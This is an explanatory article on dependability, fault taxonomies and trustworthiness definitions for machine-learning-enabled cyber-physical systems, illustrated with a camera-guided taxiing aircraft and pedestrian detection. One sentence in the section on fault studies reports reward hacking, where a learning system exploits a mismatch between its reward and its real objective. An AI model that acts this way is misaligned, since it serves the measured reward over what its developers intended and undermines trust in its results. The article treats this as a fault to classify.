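# Dependability and trustworthiness of machine-learning-enabled cyber-physical systems: definitions, attributes and measures

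## Cyber-physical systems that learn, and the classical vocabulary of dependability

In a cyber-physical system (CPS), computers sense and control a physical process. Examples include cars, aircraft, industrial robots, power grids and many medical devices. In engineering, dependability means whether people can rely on a computer system. The field that studies it developed around hardware failures and hand-written programs. Many cyber-physical systems now contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Engineers and regulators still describe these systems with the older terms, such as reliability, safety and failure. Some of these terms may not have a clear meaning for a learned component, and it may not be possible to measure what they refer to.

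The *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), from the US standards agency NIST, gives a fuller definition: a CPS combines computation, communication, sensing and actuation with a physical system to perform functions in which timing matters. It has at least a flow of decisions and either a flow of measurements from the physical world or a flow of actions to it. Vehicles have both measurements and actions, which form a loop because the vehicle's actions change what it measures next. A wrong estimate therefore affects how the vehicle moves, and the camera takes its next picture from the wrong place.

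*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023) describes the four-function pipeline that autonomous vehicles usually use to turn measurements into actions. Perception turns sensor data into a model of the surroundings, localisation works out where the vehicle is within them, planning chooses actions that lead to the goal, and control turns the plan into steering and thrust. A learned component can perform one or more of these functions. In an "end-to-end" design, a single network maps sensor inputs directly to low-level control commands. When a perception network outputs a distance in metres, engineers can measure its error against the true distance, but an end-to-end network provides no such intermediate value to check.

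### An aircraft that taxis by camera

Asaadi and colleagues use an example simple enough to illustrate the whole vocabulary. An unmanned aircraft has to taxi along a runway without a pilot's input. A camera on the wing, pointed towards the nose, sends images of 360 by 200 pixels in three colour channels, or 216,000 numbers per image, to a deep convolutional network (a neural network suited to images) with around 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. The network estimates the cross-track error, which is the distance between the nose wheel and the centreline, negative to the left and positive to the right. In the version analysed in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020), the network also estimates the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway's, and a conventional controller uses both estimates to steer. The aircraft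 should stay within 2 metres of the centreline, a limit that the project's industrial partners drew from professional pilots, and it must not run off the side of the pavement. The network is the only learned component, but the aircraft can also stray for other reasons. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), which reuses the example, lists a malfunctioning controller and obscured centreline markings as possible causes.

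The example is close to practice. Airbus's demonstrator subsidiary ended a three-year project in October 2026 after 500 hours on the tarmac testing AI-assisted ground operations from gate to gate (Comoglio, 2026, *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign*). Approval is further off. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) found in February that aviation still had no process for certifying such systems, because existing standards assume that developers derive software from requirements, whereas a network's behaviour comes from data.

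### System, function and service

The standard vocabulary goes back to a committee that two professional bodies for fault-tolerant computing set up in 1980. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues wrote its best-known statement, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), to record a minimum consensus between specialties that used the same words differently.

In the classical vocabulary of dependability, a *system* is any entity that interacts with other entities, whether hardware, software, people or the physical world. Those other entities make up its *environment*, and the *boundary* is the frontier between the system and its environment. The system's *function* is what its makers intend it to do, and the *functional specification* describes that function in terms of functionality and performance. *Service* is the system's behaviour as its user perceives it, where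 a user is any other system that receives the service. Service is correct when it implements the function, and a *failure* is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service.

Every component is itself a system, so the claim that "the system is dependable" is definite only once the analyst has specified the system's boundary. If the system is the network alone, its service is a stream of distance estimates and its user is the controller. If the system is the whole aircraft, its service is taxiing, its user is the operator, and its environment includes the runway, the weather and other traffic. When the network's estimate is wrong by half a metre for a single image and the controller barely reacts, the network may have delivered incorrect service, depending on its specification, even though the aircraft still taxis correctly.

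Avižienis and colleagues recognise that a service can comply with its specification and still fail if the specification described the function badly. This happens occasionally with a conventional controller, but it is close to normal for the taxiing network, since nobody can write a rule over 216,000 pixel values that defines what a centreline looks like. Labelled training images largely take the place of a specification, so a collection without wet tarmac leaves part of the function undescribed.

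### Two definitions of dependability

Avižienis and colleagues give two definitions of dependability. The original, based on trust, is "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". The word "justifiably" means that a user's confidence must have grounds.

Real systems sometimes fail, and the trust-based definition gives no way to tell when such a system has stopped being dependable. The failure-based definition supplies a criterion by defining dependability as the ability to avoid service failures that are "more frequent or more severe than is ...". Suppose the acceptable limits for the taxiing aircraft were one breach of the 2-metre offset per 1,000 runs and one departure from the pavement per million runs. An aircraft that breaches the offset 4 times in 10,000 runs, returning to the line each time, has failed 4 times but is within the limit for breaches. If it also leaves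 the pavement once in those runs, its observed rate of departures is 100 times the limit, and calling it dependable would be very hard to defend.

The 2004 article uses the phrase "more frequent *and* more severe" when it introduces the definition, but changes "and" to "or" in the later section that discusses it. Read literally, "and" would excuse an aircraft that ran off the pavement at an unacceptable rate, provided each excursion was mild. "Or" must be the intended reading, since the article elsewhere counts a dependability failure whenever service failures are too frequent or too severe. The survey *Soft Computing Techniques for Dependable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Atif, Latif and colleagues, 2018) nonetheless repeats the "and" version.

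*Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, gave an earlier version that also counted outages that last too long and specified that failures had to be acceptable to the users. The 2004 definition omits outage duration and the reference to users. Omitting the users seems right for a machine that moves among people who never chose to use it, such as ground crew on an apron, but it leaves open who decides what is acceptable.

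The failure-based definition is also incomplete, because it covers how often and how badly a system fails but not what anyone knows about it. An untested network could satisfy it by luck. The trust-based definition would still exclude that network, so the two set different requirements and an assessor needs both.

In this framework, trust is accepted dependence, and system A depends on system B to the extent that B's dependability affects A's. One sign of how much A trusts B is how little A does to tolerate B's failures. By that standard, a controller that steers using the network's estimate, with no second source to check it against, trusts the network almost completely, whether or not its designers thought of it that way.

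### Six attributes

Dependability covers several attributes. The definitions in the table are lightly shortened from the 2004 article, and the instances apply them to the aircraft.

| Attribute | Definition | In the taxiing aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Readiness for correct service | The taxiing function is ready when the tower clears the aircraft to move, and not out of action with a dirty lens |
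| Reliability | Continuity of correct service | The aircraft stays within 2 metres of the centreline for the whole run |
| Safety | Absence of catastrophic consequences for users and environment | The aircraft does not run off the pavement |
| Integrity | Absence of improper alterations to the system | The network on board has the same parameters as the network that engineers tested |
| Maintainability | Ability to undergo modifications and repairs | When an airport changes its markings, engineers can retrain the network and return it to service |
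| Confidentiality | Absence of unauthorised disclosure of information | Outsiders cannot obtain the camera footage or the network's parameters |

People confuse reliability and safety more often than any other pair of attributes, and the aircraft example shows how they differ. Asaadi and colleagues tie reliability to the 2-metre offset and safety to half the width of the pavement, which is 22.5 metres on a 45-metre runway. An aircraft that strays 3 metres from the line on every run is unreliable by this measure but within the safety threshold. Staying near the line makes running off the side less likely, so the attributes are connected, but evidence about one is only indirect evidence about the other.

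Attributes can also conflict, and Avižienis and colleagues give availability and safety as an example. An aircraft that stops whenever an image looks unusual will rarely run off the pavement, but it may hardly taxi on a rainy evening. Which attributes matter, and how much, depends on the application. Since no one can rule out every fault, no system is ever totally available, reliable, safe or secure, so Avižienis and colleagues want each attribute understood in a relative, probabilistic sense.

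Security is missing from the table because the framework treats it as a composite of three attributes: confidentiality, availability for authorised actions only, and integrity, with "improper" alteration meaning "unauthorised" alteration. A memory error that corrupts the network's parameters compromises the aircraft's integrity only in the general sense, whereas an intruder who replaces them also compromises it in the security sense.

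### Four means

The framework sorts the ways of achieving all this into four means, each of which deals with *faults*, the causes that people identify or suppose behind an error in the system's state. Applied to the aircraft, they look like this:

- **Fault prevention** stops faults from getting in. The developers collect images at night and in rain before they train the network.
- **Fault tolerance** avoids failures although faults are present. Asaadi and colleagues include in their model a monitor that flags images unlike the training data; on a flag, the aircraft could slow down or stop.
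- **Fault removal** reduces the number and severity of faults. Testers find that faded markings produce large errors, and the developers retrain.
- **Fault forecasting** estimates how many faults remain, how often they will arise and with what consequences. An analyst works out how often the aircraft will stray beyond 2 metres in a year of service.

Fault prevention and tolerance give a system the ability to deliver trustworthy service, while fault removal and forecasting give people grounds for confidence in that ability. The word "justifiably" in the trust-based definition refers to these grounds. None of the four is ever complete. Testing can support confidence only to the extent that the test situations resemble those the system will meet in service. Avižienis and colleagues call this degree of resemblance *coverage*, and judging it requires some description of the conditions of use.

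### Where the system will operate, and how often it meets what

For automated vehicles, that description is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is designed to operate. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, reproduces the definition from the road-vehicle standard SAE J3016, whose notes mention limits on environment, geography and time of day. An ODD for the aircraft might include dry and wet runways by day and exclude snow.

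Aviation uses the abbreviation ODD differently. In its guidance for machine-learning applications, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls the conditions for the whole system the "operational domain" (OD) and uses "ODD" for a more detailed description that covers only the learned component. Developers use the extra detail to choose training data. For example, "daylight" may be specific enough for the aircraft, but the network's developers also need to know about sun angle and glare. Anyone comparing a car maker's ODD with an aircraft maker's has to check whether each describes the whole system or only the learned component.

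Writing an ODD down is hard. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, divide it into a taxonomy, which lists parameters and their ranges, and an ontology, which records how the parameters constrain one another. The ranges are often easy. The interactions can be almost impossible to state in advance when they depend on something like weather, and so an ODD remains an approximation of real conditions. Their proposal is to build it from recorded data. Each recorded condition $x_i$ gives any new condition $x$ an affinity $\alpha_i(x)$ between 0 and 1, higher the closer the two are, and the affinities combine as

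$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr).$$

A condition $x$ belongs to the ODD if $\alpha(x)$ reaches a set threshold. For example, if $x$ has affinities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two nearby recorded conditions, then $\alpha(x) = 1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$, so $x$ is inside the ODD when the threshold is 0.7.

In this construction, repeated visits to the same condition do not change the shape of the ODD. Fog seen once counts as much as fog seen a thousand times. That is reasonable for a boundary, but it leaves out what anyone estimating a failure rate needs most, the *operational profile*: the probability distribution of the inputs a system meets in use. (The distinction is less clean in aviation, where Werner and colleagues want the learned component's ODD to contain distributions as well as ranges.)

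Suppose, for illustration, that the network makes a serious error on 0.1% of images under clear skies and on 2% under overcast skies, and that the ODD admits both. At an airport where 5% of images are overcast, the overall error rate is $0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.02$, or about 0.2%. At an airport where 60% are overcast, it is $0.4 \times 0.001 + 0.6 \times 0.02$, or about 1.2%. The error rate is about six times higher at the second airport, although the network and the ODD are the same. This is why Avižienis and colleagues insist that tests meant to estimate dependability draw their inputs from a profile representative of operation.

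For some attributes, they wrote, specialists considered evaluation unfeasible or its results not significant, because the basis in probability theory was missing or not widely accepted. One of their examples was safety with respect to accidental development faults, so the problem extends to learned components if the weaknesses of a trained network count as such faults. Assessors instead judged how developers had worked. Much of aviation's current approach is similar. What EASA calls "learning assurance" is a set of planned and systematic actions for showing that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The 2004 article says in its introduction that "a consensus has not yet emerged" on measures in general, and its taxonomy leaves them for later work.

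## What counts as a fault, an error or a failure in a learned component

Fault prevention, tolerance, removal and forecasting all depend on engineers being able to tell what a fault is. In hand-written software they usually can, because they can eventually find and correct the wrong line of code. A trained network has no line of code that describes a pedestrian or a centreline, so although the classical definitions still apply, investigators must use more judgement in applying them.

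### From fault to failure

A conventional mistake shows the classical chain most clearly. Suppose that the programmer of the taxiing aircraft's steering controller wrote a formula that divides by ground speed, and forgot that the speed can be zero. The formula contains a *fault*, which Avižienis and colleagues define as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. It leads to a failure as follows:

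1. While the aircraft moves, the fault is *dormant*: it is present but has no effect.
2. The aircraft stops. An input of zero speed *activates* the fault, and the controller's memory now holds a meaningless steering angle. This wrong value is an *error*, the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure.
3. The error *propagates* as later calculations use the value.
4. The value reaches the controller's service interface, where the nose wheel's actuator receives its commands. The controller now delivers incorrect service, so it has *failed*.

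The controller's failure is an external fault for the actuator, where it can cause another error and failure. This sequence can also stop if a limiter rejects the absurd angle or the controller overwrites it before anything uses it. Many errors never cause a failure, either because designers built in redundancy or because the system happens not to need the affected part of its state.

The chain can also be traced backwards. The programmer's slip had a cause, perhaps a rushed schedule, which had a cause of its own. In *Dependability and its Threats*, Avizienis, Laprie and Randell therefore describe a fault as a "facility for stopping recursion". Investigators have to stop somewhere, and it makes sense to stop at a cause they can repair or guard against.

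Other standards put the error before the fault. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error can be a human action that produces an incorrect result, and a fault is the manifestation of an error in software. The programmer's slip is then the error, and the bad formula is the fault. In machine learning, however, "error" usually means how far a model's outputs are from the right ones.

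### Classes of fault and modes of failure

Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, each with two classes. The last column of the table applies these viewpoints to a set of training images with no pedestrians in reflective clothing.

| Viewpoint | Classes | The gap in the training images |
|---|---|---|
| Phase of creation | Development or operational | Development |
| System boundary | Internal or external | Internal, through its effect on the network |
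| Phenomenological cause | Natural or human-made | Human-made |
| Dimension | Hardware or software | Software |
| Objective | Malicious or non-malicious | Non-malicious |
| Intent | Deliberate or non-deliberate | Non-deliberate if nobody thought of it, deliberate if somebody left it out to save money |
| Capability | Accidental or due to incompetence | Either |
| Persistence | Permanent or transient | Permanent until the developers retrain |

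Classifying faults from eight viewpoints, with two classes each, would give 256 combinations. Most make no sense. For example, a fault caused by a cosmic ray cannot be deliberate. Avižienis and colleagues found 31 likely combinations and arranged them in three overlapping groups: development faults, physical faults that affect hardware, and interaction faults that come from outside the system during use.

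The gap in the images, a badly chosen network architecture and a training run that stopped too early can each fall into the same four of the 31 combinations, depending on intent and capability. The scheme distinguishes these faults from a cosmic ray or an intruder but not from one another, although the differences between them are what a developer most needs to know.

Failure modes can be described from four viewpoints. The *domain* of a failure is whether the service's content, its timing, or both are wrong. If both are wrong, the service has either halted or become erratic. *Detectability* is whether the system signals the failure to its users, and *consistency* is whether all users perceive the same incorrect service. The *consequences* range from minor, where the harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service, to catastrophic, where the harm is orders of magnitude larger than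 that benefit.

These viewpoints apply to learned components with little trouble. If a network reports an empty road when somebody is standing there, it has a content failure, which is unsignalled because the output looks like any other. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) argued that machine learning has its own kinds of fault, such as those in the training set, but no failure modes of its own, because such faults only make some outputs wrong for some inputs. That seems right at the component's boundary, but the concept of a fault is harder to apply to learned components than that of a failure.

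### A pedestrian in unusual clothing

Clothing can interfere with automatic braking for pedestrians. Carrier Management (2025) reported a study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that found reflective clothing meant to make people conspicuous to drivers may make them invisible to crash-prevention systems. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* describes tests by the American motoring organisation AAA, in which the effect of high-visibility clothing at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. In these 2025 tests, the systems avoided 60% of night-time collisions, up from none in 2019.

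Tests of whole vehicles show what the car did but not which part was responsible. Suppose investigators have traced a missed detection to a perception network. The camera delivered a clear image of a person in a reflective jacket, but the network reported an empty road. The fault could still be assigned to at least five places.

**The data.** The training set contained few people in such jackets or none. The repair is to collect and label more images and retrain.

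The weights, which are the network's adjustable parameters, are the strongest candidate for the dormant internal fault because they are on board the car and turn the image into the wrong answer. But no single weight is wrong in the way that a line of code can be, and an engineer who adjusted the weights by hand for this jacket could hardly tell what else would change. In practice, engineers usually retrain the network instead.

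The fault may lie in the network's architecture. The network may be too small, or may shrink its input images too much, to distinguish a torso from a few bright strips. The developers then need a different network or a second sensor, such as radar.

The specification required the component to "detect pedestrians" but did not mention clothing. It should be amended first, or the next team of data collectors and testers will also overlook clothing.

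**The input.** Calling the jacket an external fault still leaves an internal fault to be found among the other four answers, because in the classical scheme an external fault can do harm only through a *vulnerability*, an internal fault that lets it in. It also leads to a poor repair. Developers can't control what pedestrians wear, so the remaining option is to remove night driving from the operational design domain.

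Learning theory offers a more exact division. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from the aircraft, rail and car industries, distinguish four functions: the target $f$; the closest function to it that the architecture can represent, $h_{\theta^*}$; the best function obtainable from the training data, $h_{\hat\theta}$; and the function that the training procedure actually found, $h_{\theta'}$. For a single input with a numerical output, the total discrepancy splits into three parts:

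$$f - h_{\theta'} = (f - h_{\theta^*}) + (h_{\theta^*} - h_{\hat\theta}) + (h_{\hat\theta} - h_{\theta'})$$

The parts correspond to the architecture, the data and the search for weights. Since $f$ is unknown, nobody can compute the three shares for a particular jacket. The formula also has no term for the specification, because it takes $f$ as given.

Investigators can change something and test the network again. Suppose it misses 30% of pedestrians in reflective jackets. Retraining with 5,000 new images reduces this to 4%, and training a larger network on the old images reduces it to 6%. Either repair works, so both the data and the architecture qualify as the cause. This is compatible with the classical definition, which requires only an adjudged or hypothesised cause. Fault forecasting is harder to apply, because it includes estimating how many faults remain, and that number depends on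 how the investigators group the misses. They could count one fault for all reflective clothing or a separate one for each kind of jacket.

### A failure of the network, an error in the car

The wrong output is much easier to classify than its cause. Under Avižienis and colleagues' rule, a component fails when an error reaches its external state, but the error remains internal to the system containing it. The wrong output has crossed the network's service interface but not the car's, so the network has failed, while the car may still be driving perfectly well at that moment.

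What happens next depends on the other components. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, analyses a braking aid for aircraft in which a network looks for No Entry signs at the edge of the runway. A post-processing step confirms a sign if the network has detected it in at least 6 of 12 successive images. One missed image is a failure of the network that the aircraft absorbs. If each image had an independent 10% chance of a miss, the chance of 7 or more misses in 12 would be

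$$\sum_{k=7}^{12}\binom{12}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{12-k} \approx 5\times10^{-5},$$

or about one sign in 20,000. Much of the gap between a mediocre network and an acceptable system comes from arrangements like this one, and from the assumption that the misses are independent.

Whether a missed image counts as an error or a failure also depends on what the learned component includes. Pai counts the post-processing as part of the component, so a single missed image is an error inside it, and the component fails only if it does not confirm the sign.

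### Insufficiencies and triggering conditions

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) extends the classical chain of fault, error and failure back into development. Limitations of the training data or the architecture cause *insufficiencies* in the trained model. Certain inputs, the *triggering conditions*, expose an insufficiency and produce an erroneous output. A safety-related failure occurs if post-processing does not compensate for that output well enough to prevent an unsafe action.

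| Burton's model | Nearest classical term | The pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Limitation of data or architecture | Cause of a development fault | No reflective jackets among the training images |
| Insufficiency of the model | Dormant internal fault | Poor response to people with bright strips on their clothes |
| Triggering condition | Activation pattern | A reflective jacket in the headlights |
| Erroneous output | Failure of the network, error in the car | "Road clear" |
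| Safety-related failure | Failure of the larger system | No request to brake |

An insufficiency is a weakness that a model shows on some range of inputs. The main advantage of the concept is that an analyst can describe, measure and guard against the weakness without deciding which weights are responsible. The data and the architecture are then treated as causes of the insufficiency, which is more natural than having to choose one of them as the fault.

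Burton excludes wrong outputs caused by running the model on faulty hardware or software, and leaves them to the older functional safety standards. If a memory error corrupts the weights and the car misses the same pedestrian, that miss falls under those standards, even though the car behaves the same way in both cases. When adapting a standard method of safety analysis, Burton also loosely calls types of insufficiency "failure modes", a term the classical scheme reserves for the ways in which service goes wrong.

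The terms "triggering condition" and "insufficiency" come from ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), the road-vehicle standard on the "safety of the intended functionality". It defines a *functional insufficiency* as either an *insufficiency of specification* or a *performance insufficiency*. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition activates it. A performance insufficiency is a limitation of technical capability, such as a sensor's short range, that has the same effect. Both definitions also cover an inability to prevent or detect certain kinds of foreseeable misuse. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The circumstance that leads to the mistake is the triggering condition, and the low accuracy of perception is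 the performance insufficiency.

Functional insufficiency is a narrower notion than the classical fault because its definition includes hazard. A weakness that only makes the ride jerky does not count, and a weakness remains a "potential" functional insufficiency until analysts have established that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour or to such an inability.

Whether to call functional insufficiencies faults is partly a matter of convenience. ISO concedes in its introduction that they could be interpreted as systematic faults, but keeps them separate because ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with departures from it. A car that performs exactly as designed but cannot detect reflective jackets does not meet that assumption.

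According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the separation creates extra work because the two frameworks must be kept consistent. A single problem can also fall under both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of a cracked camera lens that lets moisture condense inside. The crack is a hardware fault under ISO 26262, and the condensation is an environmental effect under ISO 21448. ISO has listed ISO 21448 for revision since October 2025.

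### Random or systematic

In functional safety, faults are either random or systematic. A worn component breaks unpredictably, and engineers assign it a failure rate. A software bug is a systematic fault that produces the same failure whenever the same conditions recur, so engineers usually require a rigorous development process instead of assigning a rate. The classification of a learned component's faults therefore determines whether engineers may assign a probability to its failures.

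*Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) notes that the general standard, IEC 61508, treats software faults as systematic. That would make every fault of a learned model systematic, although the standard is not explicit about machine learning. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues instead that training is a statistical process and the resulting decisions contain random errors, so the algorithm has a failure probability that must count against the system's budget for dangerous failures.

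Pai's analysis resolves most of the disagreement. A network that no longer learns in use always gives the same output for the same input, and in that sense its failures are as systematic as those of any program. The input varies, however. If images arrive according to some probability distribution, the share that the network gets wrong is also a probability, even if nothing inside the network is random. Training involves chance, and two runs on the same data may produce different networks, but the car uses only one of them.

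The 2020 paper is right that a failure probability exists, and those who call the faults systematic are right about how the failures cluster. In the runway-sign example, suppose the network misses the same 10% of signs in every image because of how they look, and never misses the rest. Its miss rate per image is still 10%, but the system now fails to confirm one sign in ten, about 2,000 times as often as it would if misses were independent. Pai acknowledges that successive images are correlated and uses the independent model only to set requirements. Verification has to use realistic image sequences. Similarly, twelve looks at the person in the reflective jacket are not twelve independent chances to detect them, because the jacket is the same each time.

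### What developers report

Another way to find out what counts as a fault is to look at what developers fix. For *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) labelled 1,059 items by hand: 477 discussions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and 271 issues and pull requests and 311 code changes from GitHub. All concerned programs built with the widely used software frameworks TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch. Only 149 items described a fault specific to deep learning. The team then interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners, which added 226 mentions of faults, for a total of 375.

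They built their categories from the bottom up, grouping similar labels until a further round of labelling produced no new groups. The resulting taxonomy has 92 specific fault types under five headings: the model, its tensors and inputs, training, the use of graphics processors, and the programming interface. They then asked 21 other developers about 15 categories, and at least half of the developers had encountered each of 13 of them.

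Without the interviews, 27 of the 92 fault types would be missing. "Not enough training data" came up 14 times in the interviews and never in the online material, while "Wrong labels for training data" came up 12 times in the interviews and once online. People post questions online when a program crashes over the shape of an array, but they have less reason to do so when a network merely performs worse than it should. Faults that only degrade performance are more worrying in a vehicle, because a fault that crashes the program has probably already stopped the developers from shipping it.

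Even with that correction, the taxonomy covers only mistakes that people noticed and could explain. A network can fail to detect the jacket even when nobody has made any of these mistakes. The fault data also calls for some caution. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024) examined 490 faults from five collections that researchers use to test debugging tools. Of the 305 eligible faults, 15.4% (about 47) met their conditions for realism, and they could reproduce only 54% of those.

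Later studies have applied the method to systems that act, with larger samples. *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs* (2025) classified 885 bugs from 80 robot projects, and *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) collected 13,602 faults from 40 systems in which AI models carry out tasks as agents. In the second study's survey of 145 developers, 83.8% of respondents said the taxonomy covered the faults they had met.

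Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, added an important kind of fault, a fault in the reward itself. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021) classifies only 27 labelled faults, in 11 categories. *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026), which concerns language models, lists 16 types of fault in five families. One family covers faults in the reward, including reward hacking, where the system exploits a mismatch between the reward and the real objective. Such a fault can exist even when the code and the training run are correct, because it lies in how someone expressed the goal.

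Research on robots that run on foundation models has moved towards classifying failures. These robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements end to end. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) replayed the logs and videos of every unsuccessful trial and classified the trial by its earliest causal error. If a robot gripped an object off-centre and then drifted from its path, the trial counted as a bad grip. This method follows the classical chain from fault to error to failure, but it traces the cause back only to the first visible deviation, not into the network.

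*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) separates semantic failures, such as misunderstanding the scene, from execution failures, such as an unstable grasp or endlessly repeating a movement. Execution failures were common with every model tested. However, the term "execution failure" describes only what the arm did, and a robot might repeat a movement because it has misread the scene.

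### When examples replace the specification

Identifying a fault, an error or a failure requires somebody to recognise correct service. For most software, a written specification defines correct service, at least in principle. For a network, labelled images largely replace that specification, and they do not define the correct output for a jacket that appears in none of them. Delseny and colleagues list "specifiability" among the main challenges for certification, and Burton considers it infeasible, in all but the most trivial applications, to specify the right output for every input.

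Developers can narrow the gap with more detailed requirements. For the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road", Burton asks which characteristics make something a pedestrian, from what distance and behind how much cover the system must detect one, and how many misclassifications in a row are tolerable. Such requirements often permit a bounded amount of deviation, so if the specification allows the network to miss 10% of images, missing a single pedestrian does not violate it.

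The classical reply is that a service can comply with its specification and still fail, because failure is judged against the intended function. The missed pedestrian is therefore a failure, and it reveals a fault in the specification. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) describes unintentional failures as outcomes that are "formally correct but completely unsafe". In classical terms, these are ordinary failures.

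This reply is enough in the case of the person in the jacket, because everybody agrees that the car should have detected a human being, even if the training set had gaps or the requirements tolerated some errors.

Appealing to the intention helps less when people disagree about it or never had a precise one. *Faster and Better?* (2026) found 22 bugs in the benchmarks that researchers use to compare robot models, and several of them are disagreements about what the task is. In one, the instruction is to place a shoe on a mat, but the automatic checker also requires the toe to point a certain way, as it does in the demonstrations. A robot that puts the shoe on the mat backwards has followed the instruction but not the demonstrations. The paper's fix was to drop the toe requirement, which is sensible, but someone who wanted a tidy row of shoes could reasonably have changed the instruction instead.

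The other limit is timing. Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures can be "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise one only afterwards, from its consequences. That is enough for an accident investigator, but a tester needs the right answer for 10,000 images before the car goes on sale, and so has to decide in advance whether a life-size figure on a bus advertisement is a pedestrian. The labelling rules that record these decisions are themselves a specification and can also have omissions.

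## Trustworthiness: competing definitions and lists of attributes

Engineers judge dependability by whether a system does what its makers intended. That standard is of little use when the people affected object to that intention, or when nobody outside the company can find out how the system performs. Many authors use *trustworthiness* to cover these cases too, while others treat it as little more than another name for dependability.

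### Trust and trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is a property of a system, whereas trust is a state of whoever relies on it. *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems* (Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, 2026), a literature review, describes trust as a willingness to depend on a system or confidence that it will work as intended. Either can exist without the other. An airline may refuse a trustworthy taxiing system because the airline has no way to assess it, and a driver may stop watching the road after two uneventful years with a driver-assistance system that still needs supervision.

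Avižienis and colleagues use a less demanding definition of trust, which is accepted dependence. The acceptance can be unthinking, or even unwilling where there is no alternative. By this definition, a baggage handler who walks past the taxiing aircraft every day without considering how it steers trusts it, although the handler may have no attitude towards it that a questionnaire could measure. Machines can also trust in this sense, even though they have no state of mind.

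Trustworthiness may not be a property of the system alone. *Towards an Architectural Framework and Method for Realizing Trustworthy Complex Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ramli and Törngren, 2022) treats it as a relation, either between technical systems or between a system and the people it concerns. *Trustworthiness in Digital Twin Systems* (Lam, van Moorsel and Pourmirza, 2026) separates general trustworthiness, which means meeting a baseline of obligations, from trustworthiness for a particular task. (Digital twins are virtual models that exchange data with their physical counterparts in both directions.) On either view, the statement that an aircraft is trustworthy is incomplete until someone adds for what, and perhaps to whom. This does not make trustworthiness a matter of opinion, just as engineers can measure a bridge's strength even though the bridge is strong enough only for some loads.

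### Four definitions

Dependability was originally defined as a kind of trustworthiness. Deswarte and Powell, in *MAFTIA's Interpretation of the IFIP 10.4 Terminology*, quote the definition from Laprie's 1992 book, which is the trustworthiness of a computer system such that people can justifiably rely on its service. The 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues dropped the word from its definition and instead listed trustworthiness as a similar concept, along with survivability and high confidence. They concluded that these concepts were "essentially equivalent in their goals" to dependability and addressed similar threats, which is a weaker claim than saying that the terms mean the same thing.

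NIST's 2017 framework for cyber-physical systems makes trustworthiness one of nine "aspects", each at the root of a tree of concerns. In *Ontology-Based Reasoning about the Trustworthiness of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Balduccini, Griffor and colleagues (2018) describe the tree for trustworthiness, which branches into security, privacy, safety, reliability and resilience. Security includes cybersecurity, which includes confidentiality, and developers address confidentiality by giving the system some property, such as encryption. A concern counts as satisfied only if everything below it is.

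If the taxiing aircraft sends its camera footage unencrypted although the design requires encryption, confidentiality is unsatisfied, and so are cybersecurity, security and trustworthiness, even if the aircraft never leaves the centreline. The rule is useful for tracing what a missing property affects, but it is too strict for judging whether a system is trustworthy, since hardly any real system would pass. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2004 advice to treat attributes as matters of degree. Balduccini and colleagues note that their method could be extended to handle quantities.

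The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 5723 (2022) defines trustworthiness as "the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Each part of this differs from the 2004 wording:

- **Stakeholders** replace users, so the people on the apron may count as well as the airline.
- **Expectations** replace the intended function. Expectations can conflict, and they can also be too low. Taken literally, a carmaker could make its cars more trustworthy by advertising them more modestly.
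- **Verifiable** replaces "justifiably". It requires that somebody could check the system but not that anybody has. Justification can come from weaker evidence than verification, such as long experience with similar systems, but there has to be some.

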